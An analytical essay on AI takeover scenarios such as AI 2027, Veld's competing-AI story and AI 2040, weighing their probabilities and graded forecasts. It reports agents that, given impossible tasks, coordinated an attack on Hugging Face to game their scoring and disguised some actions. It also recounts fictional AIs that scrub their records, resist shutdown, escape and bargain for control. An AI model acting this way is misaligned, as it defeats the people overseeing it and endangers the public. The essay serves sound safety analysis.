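Tversky and Kahneman also found that scenarios make a plan seem too likely to succeed. People can easily imagine the series of likely steps by which a plan succeeds, but not all of the many unlikely ways it could fail. The plans of the Omega Team, Clippy and Agent-5 all succeed. Readers see how each step works, but not everything that might have stopped it, such as a journalist, a faulty cable or a suspicious accountant. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate how likely it is.

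### Six steps at 80%

Suppose a plot has six necessary steps, each with an independent 80% chance of happening. The chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A reader who finds every step convincing could easily conclude that the whole plot is likely, when it would fail about three times out of four. This calculation applies especially to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which needs about six things to go right after the vote.

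Some of those steps may deserve less than 80%. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was good on technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor say, and he conceded, that its predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction. A theft, a leak and a committee's vote are predictions about society. They also come after 2026, and *AI 2027* says its forecast becomes much less certain then because its authors can no longer just extend existing trends.

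But an ending can be much more probable than any one plot that leads to it. If there were 20 mutually exclusive ways for AI to take over, each with a 2% chance, a story about any one of them would be 98% likely to be wrong, but the chance of a takeover would still be 40%. Alexander describes *AI 2027* as something like an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly. The complete plot must be less likely than that, and the authors can accept this and still worry about a takeover. A critic who wants to show that a takeover is unlikely has to consider the other routes too, and someone who believes in the 40% has to argue for the other 19, because one vivid story doesn't show that they exist.

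Multiplying is also wrong when the steps depend on one another. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI alignment is fairly easy, in which case each of the six steps succeeds 98% of the time. If alignment is hard, each succeeds only 26% of the time. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six succeed is now 66%, because they mostly succeed or fail together. If success at one step instead made others less likely, the chance could be far below the 26% that multiplying gives. For example, merging the American AI companies helps OpenBrain stay ahead of China, but it also makes seizing power more tempting to someone on the committee. If each of six steps has an 80% chance, the whole plot could have any chance from 0% to 80%. A careful estimate has to use the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened.

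If every step also has a backup that independently works 80% of the time, each step has a 96% chance of succeeding, and the six together have a 78% chance. In Tegmark's escape scenario, Prometheus can turn to Fred if Steve fails, so the escape is more likely than a chain of named people and lucky events suggests. A critic can't assume there are no backups just because the story leaves them out. But an author can easily invent them, and a clever AI's backups might share a weakness.

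### How could anyone tell which explanation is right?

An experiment could show how much of a takeover story's effect comes from detail alone. One group would estimate the chance that AI takes control of the world by 2035. Another would read a plot that ends in such a takeover, then estimate the chance of both that exact plot and a takeover by any route. If the second group learned something from the story, their estimate for a takeover by any route should be higher than the first group's and at least as high as their own estimate for the plot. If they thought the plot was more likely than a takeover by any route, they would be making the same mistake as the students who read about Linda.

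This would reveal more about readers than about why authors choose such plots. But authors also read their own drafts, and *AI 2027* says that painting the whole picture can make its team "realize that a possibility is more or less likely". Writing a vivid story might therefore have strengthened the belief that inspired it. The one recorded change gives this idea little support, since Kokotajlo moved his date for the intelligence explosion later while the team was writing. His estimates of the probability of a takeover, before and after writing, would be better evidence.

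To separate belief from storytelling, someone could ask the authors to list every decision that they think could still prevent a takeover and estimate how much each would change the probability of one. The single committee vote would reflect what they believe if one decision accounted for most of the total, but it would owe more to the needs of the story if 20 decisions mattered about equally. A fast takeoff would probably keep the list short, because it limits how often anyone can act, but it doesn't explain why one meeting would matter far more than all the others.

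The team could also run its tabletop exercise several times from the same starting point, first with the usual players and then with three equally advanced companies, a parliament and a few regulators. If the outcome still depended on one player's choice in most games, the size of the original cast would not explain the vote well.

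## Have real events, and the AI 2027 team's later scenarios, kept to one leader and one vote?

*AI 2027* makes many dated predictions, and its team graded the ones for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026). The team put progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored 15 predictions, each by the real pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. They averaged the scores within each category, such as computing power, and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. The plain mean of the 15 scores is 75%, and the median is 84%. The team preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, and it cares more about what AIs can do.

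The individual results varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, reaching a yearly rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. AI's contribution to research got a low score because the team had mostly changed its mind about how much AI was already helping when the story began, according to one of the graders in a discussion at Second Thoughts.

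In April 2026 an independent tracker of 53 of the scenario's predictions listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track. Those 27 are about half of the total, or 61% if the nine that couldn't be tested yet are excluded. The count gives a minor benchmark score the same weight as a major political event, so it is a poor measure of whether the story as a whole is coming true.

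The newest grading, from August 2026, is more favourable. The AI Futures Project now estimates that reality is moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and uses 75% for its own forecasts. Part of the rise may be because the team dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. If all events moved at 75% of the scenario's speed, December 2026 would correspond to about July 2026 in the scenario, China would steal Agent-2 in September 2027, and the committee would meet in August 2028.

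### A story can be on schedule and still be wrong

Thefts and committee decisions may not keep pace with software. From the August update on, the team's dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so they leave out political decisions, including the kind on which the endings of *AI 2027* depend. If a government slowed AI down, the dates would be wrong, but that wouldn't show that the team had misjudged the technology.

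So far, AI 2027's plot has matched real events less closely than its pace has. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, whereas the February grading estimated that the real leader, which it did not name, was at most two months ahead. A reader of that grading doubted that there was a single leader, because different companies were ahead in different areas.

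Events in China have not followed the scenario either. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI companies into one project in mid-2026, but the August grading found no sign of this. At 75% of the predicted pace, the merger wasn't due until about the beginning of November, so in August it might only have been late. That explanation no longer works, or soon won't. The scenario was much closer on quantities. It put China's best AI about six months behind America's, and the team measures the gap at about seven. The team still considers 12% a reasonable guess for China's share of the world's AI computing power.

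The closer American race matters to the ending because the scenario's committee can slow American AI by giving orders to one company. With several companies at the front, an order to one would mainly help the others. The companies' lead over the public also looked small at first. The same reader of the February grading thought customers were getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies' own staff.

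By the end of the year that estimate looked too low. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release them, and some thought training should stop. The situation resembles OpenBrain's in September 2027, with a worried staff and an AI that outsiders can't examine, but it involves two companies instead of one.

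### What 700 agents did to Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of computer security tasks, which each agent was supposed to do alone. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early account that they did this to steal the test answers. In August an outside investigation reached a different conclusion.

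According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for a way to cheat. They soon had the right answers, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

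Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but the records were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AIs, which often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and the report didn't cover a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. So the numbers are good evidence of the size of the attack but don't cover everything OpenAI's agents did that summer.

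Two agents acted somewhat like leaders in the attack, but others would probably have done much the same without them. One started the main message board, and the other gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on it. Agents had already set up a different board about five hours before the main one, and many were working on the assigned projects before the assignments went out. The LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, but its refusal didn't stop the attack. The attack needed many agents with impossible tasks and a shared system through which they could find one another.

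Gwern's Clippy also breaks out during a routine experiment that nobody is watching closely. But these agents acted only to get a passing score. Their runs ended within days, and people spent the following months arguing about what to do.

### Who responded?

In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower has to leak the evidence against Agent-4, and a committee takes up the matter within weeks. In 2026, OpenAI itself announced the break-in, called it a warning shot and let outside investigators in. METR asked all AI companies to keep records of such incidents and let independent researchers examine the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. A LessWrong reader thought OpenAI had too much control over the investigation and wanted a law requiring companies to accept one after any sufficiently serious incident.

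Governments were slower. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly including papers on safety incidents, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

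OpenBrain's executives thought Congress and the courts were too slow to matter, but nobody at the real companies can be so sure. Still, none of these bodies has stopped anything yet. A lawsuit may take years, and a bill may fail. Whether they are effective depends on how fast AI research advances in the meantime.

METR published its report 44 days after the end of the period it covers, which is quick for an investigation of this size. At OpenBrain's speed in September 2027, a company would do six years' worth of ordinary research in those 44 days, and about 17 years' worth before California filed its suit. The response in 2026 shows that many people will act after a visible failure, but not that they could keep up with a fast takeoff.

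Some failures may also go undetected. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Luisa Rodriguez raised this incident with Kokotajlo and asked why companies couldn't just keep learning from such mistakes. He replied that a clever AI that realises it is misaligned may hide the fact until it no longer needs to, so testing can't reliably find every fault. The agents of July 2026 give this some support, because METR found that about 7% of the records it checked contained actions that an agent had disguised, though always on a small scale. More capable agents might have left the investigators less evidence.

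For the same reason, we can't tell from the events of 2026 whether a point of no return is near. If Kokotajlo's argument of 2020 is right, that point could pass while courts and parliaments are still busy and AIs still seem to be under control. The many actors of December 2026 were responding to a noisy attack that had a limited aim.

### Veld adds two rivals and lets Agent-4 fight back

Six months before the break-in, the AI Futures Project published a scenario that revises the single-leader assumption. Steven Veld wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland. He kept the dates of *AI 2027* but made two main changes. OpenBrain now has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 doesn't accept being shut down. Most of his smaller changes favour people. Aligning an AI is slightly easier and the American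 government is somewhat more competent, though AIs are also better at persuading and manipulating people.

Competing companies release powerful AIs to the public sooner, because they need customers to pay for their data centres. In late spring 2027, a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's AI to update the software that controls its medication. The AI removes a safety check to make the program faster, knowing this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. People protest, and Congress orders the companies to hand over their best models for testing. When a whistleblower reveals in October that Agent-4 seems to be misaligned, the public and the government are ready to believe it. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge.

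The President then has the two leading AIs examine each other. Elaris's Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its records, and it draws attention to anything suspicious about Elara-3. Human experts can say only that Agent-4 is more likely misaligned than not, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down on that basis.

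This decision replaces the committee vote, but it comes too late because Agent-4, expecting trouble, has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In China, the copy allies with the country's leading AI, which is also misaligned. When China stops using the copy too, it escapes to computers around the world, publishes itself online for anyone to run, and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination. Over a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil.

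The table lists the choices that do most to shape the ending. The last column is partly guesswork, since Veld wrote only one branch.

| When (2027) | Who chooses | Choice | Likely result of the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Elaris | Keeps its AI's reasoning readable | Perhaps no aligned AI when people need one |
| September | Agent-4 | Lets Chinese hackers steal it | A riskier escape without an ally |
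| October | China's AI | Joins Agent-4 | Agent-4 has little computing power after its shutdown |
| October | The President | Shuts Agent-4 down | A misaligned AI keeps working inside a leading company |
| November | Over a dozen governments | Start using Agent-4 | The misaligned AIs have less to bargain with |
| December | The President, on Elara-3's advice | Limits retaliation after an Iranian attack | A world war and an attempted takeover |
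| December | The White House | Accepts a deal between the AIs | Another attempt at takeover |

The attack in December is a drone strike on an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally have been hoping for a world war, because they put their chance of taking over at only 10% and most of that depends on people fighting one another. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone force and stops there. The two AIs then offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe, and all three will design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. The White House agrees. Most other governments know only about the public part, a treaty to limit AI.

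If the misaligned AIs had a 10% chance of winning a war and people would otherwise have kept everything, a government that cared only about its average share of space would rather have fought than accept the peace, since fighting gave it an expected 90% instead of a certain 25%. Veld answers that Elara-3, like the people it represents, would rather be sure of a smaller share than risk losing everything, and that it also wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause.

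### Many actors in November, four in December

No single choice in this plot matters as much as the vote appears to in *AI 2027*. The President's order removes Agent-4 from OpenBrain, but by then Agent-4 can go elsewhere. Elaris's decision in the spring may matter more, although nobody at the time thinks the fate of the world depends on it. While its rivals adopt AI reasoning that people can't read, Elaris waits until its researchers can adopt it without making the AI misbehave. Without Elara-3, every AI in the December negotiations might have been misaligned.

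Another company might have made the same choice if Elaris hadn't, and Veld thinks this is one of the main effects of having several leaders. Suppose three companies each have an independent 30% chance of building an aligned AI. The chance that at least one succeeds, giving people a capable AI on their side, is then 66%, compared with 30% for a single company. But the chance that at least one builds a misaligned AI, which people would need an aligned AI to counter, rises from 70% to 97%.

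The number of effective actors grows until November, when they include the merged American company, the governments of China and the United States, the countries that might take Agent-4 in, and three powerful AIs. The number then falls quickly as the three AIs settle the terms of peace among themselves, and the White House is the only human party that knows what it is agreeing to. The plot begins with several leaders and ends with a bargain much like the one in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

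The resemblance surprised Veld. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether the resemblance reflects something about the world or his own lack of imagination, and he took the idea of Consensus-1 from the earlier story. In a note, he says the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into war, and that he chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. The ending is therefore weak evidence that events with many actors tend to end in one grand bargain.

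Kokotajlo found the sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, but said that similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He also conceded a critic's objection that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in his own slowdown ending. If Agent-4 would probably have resisted, the committee's vote would only have started a contest with it.

One reader thought Veld gave the public too much credit. The reader argued that polls rank AI among the least important issues, that four deaths in a hospital would be news for a day, and that it might take an accident that killed 10,000 people to change policy. Events in 2026 partly contradict this. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, but it led to a lawsuit and helped put AI safety before Congress. The reader may still be right about voters. In its August grading, the team called its forecast of public concern about AI its biggest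 error because the survey it had chosen showed no increase, though it suspects it chose the wrong survey.

### Is Plan A one signature or ten years of meetings?

The team's next large scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, was published in July 2026. It describes what its authors think should happen, rather than trying to predict what will. In it, the United States and China agree to hold back the intelligence explosion, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

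Plan A needs an agreement at some point in the year or two before the race is over, preferably while the United States is still ahead, because the authors expect China to be more willing to agree when it is losing. If nobody offers one, the race continues and the later steps never happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the agreement the "linchpin", and Rodriguez asks Kokotajlo about the "decision point" that a president will face in 2028 or 2029. These descriptions make it look like another single decisive moment, but the offer doesn't have to come on a particular day or from a particular president. China might propose a deal first, as its leader does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

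Signing the agreement also settles very little, because the two countries still have to find the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The authors think they could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. Companies must publish how they train their AIs. From the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared limit on AI capability in steps, stopping in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They then use those AIs to work on alignment for several years.

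Each increase in the limit is a new decision, and either side can refuse. In his conversation with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials from each government continuing to plan together after the two sides sign a treaty. He compares the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two sides spied on each other but kept their staffs in constant contact.

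The figures in *AI 2040* suggest that keeping the agreement would be at least as hard as making it. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the scenario gives a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 6.3% a year. The agreement would have to survive that risk each year, even as leaders changed and new disputes arose.

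The plan tries to make a collapse of the deal survivable. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes its most unusual part, in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal breaks down, each country can quickly reach the other's newest machines, so each would rather destroy its own than let the other take them. The race would then restart from roughly where it stopped. If the machines survived, Kokotajlo thinks it might restart with ten or even 100 times as much computing power and move much faster. A breakdown would therefore bring a second crisis, whose outcome could depend on whether two frightened governments destroyed some of their most valuable equipment. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, concedes that building the data centres is a good idea only if the destruction is reliable, the inspections work, and developing AI quickly has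 large benefits.

A complete halt, which the AI 2027 team calls Plan S, would require fewer decisions while it lasted. The team has some sympathy for it but expects it to fall apart within about ten years and the race to resume. Astral Codex Ten mentions two precedents: the START nuclear treaties, which lasted for decades before lapsing in 2026, and the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, which barely survived two years. The longer a reader expects an AI agreement to last, the more reason they have to choose a halt over Plan A, which makes quick use of the time an agreement provides.

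### The handover

In the plan's last step, around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, while human governments go on making ordinary policy. Every earlier step is meant to be reversible. After this one, people could take back control only if the AIs allowed it, so an undetected fault in the AIs' goals would be permanent.

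Plan A places the handover of control to AIs about ten years later than *AI 2027* does, and people choose it openly. They set the date and could postpone it, whereas in the race ending of *AI 2027* the public doesn't know that people have lost control until long after it has happened. Astral Codex Ten explains that the intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover mainly for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

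The number of people who can affect the outcome shrinks in *AI 2027* as OpenBrain pulls ahead, but grows in Plan A. There, open research lets other companies and countries catch up, and each country regulates its own companies and can check on the other countries. More actors can raise an alarm, and no small group has the only powerful AIs. But more actors can also block a decision or break the rules, which may be partly why the authors give the agreement only about an even chance of lasting ten years.

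The AI 2027 team doesn't think Plan A is likely to begin. Rodriguez and Cox give the team's estimate as 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it, and Friedman reports individual estimates of 3% to 15% for Plan A itself. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, the team considers Plan D, in which the race goes on, the most likely path, at 25% to 50%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A goes ahead.

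Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. This is a strong objection to the opening of the story, where an unusually wise American government makes the right choice because the team wrote it that way. The team did try to make China behave realistically, but they expect fierce opposition from the leading American AI companies, and their story doesn't show how a president would overcome it. The objection has less force against the later chapters, which are about whether an agreement could work if two governments wanted one. A reader of the team's announcement also noticed that no politician in the story tries to take over the AI companies, though if voters come to fear them, a politician might find that simpler than regulating them jointly with China.

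Kokotajlo has since moved away from starting with an agreement. He told Rodriguez that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. For example, he suggested that companies might have to keep 80% of their computing power for customers and use no more than 20% for research. Such a limit could start out lenient and become stricter, and it wouldn't need Beijing's consent. The team published tentative proposals for American rules in August 2026, a month after Plan A.
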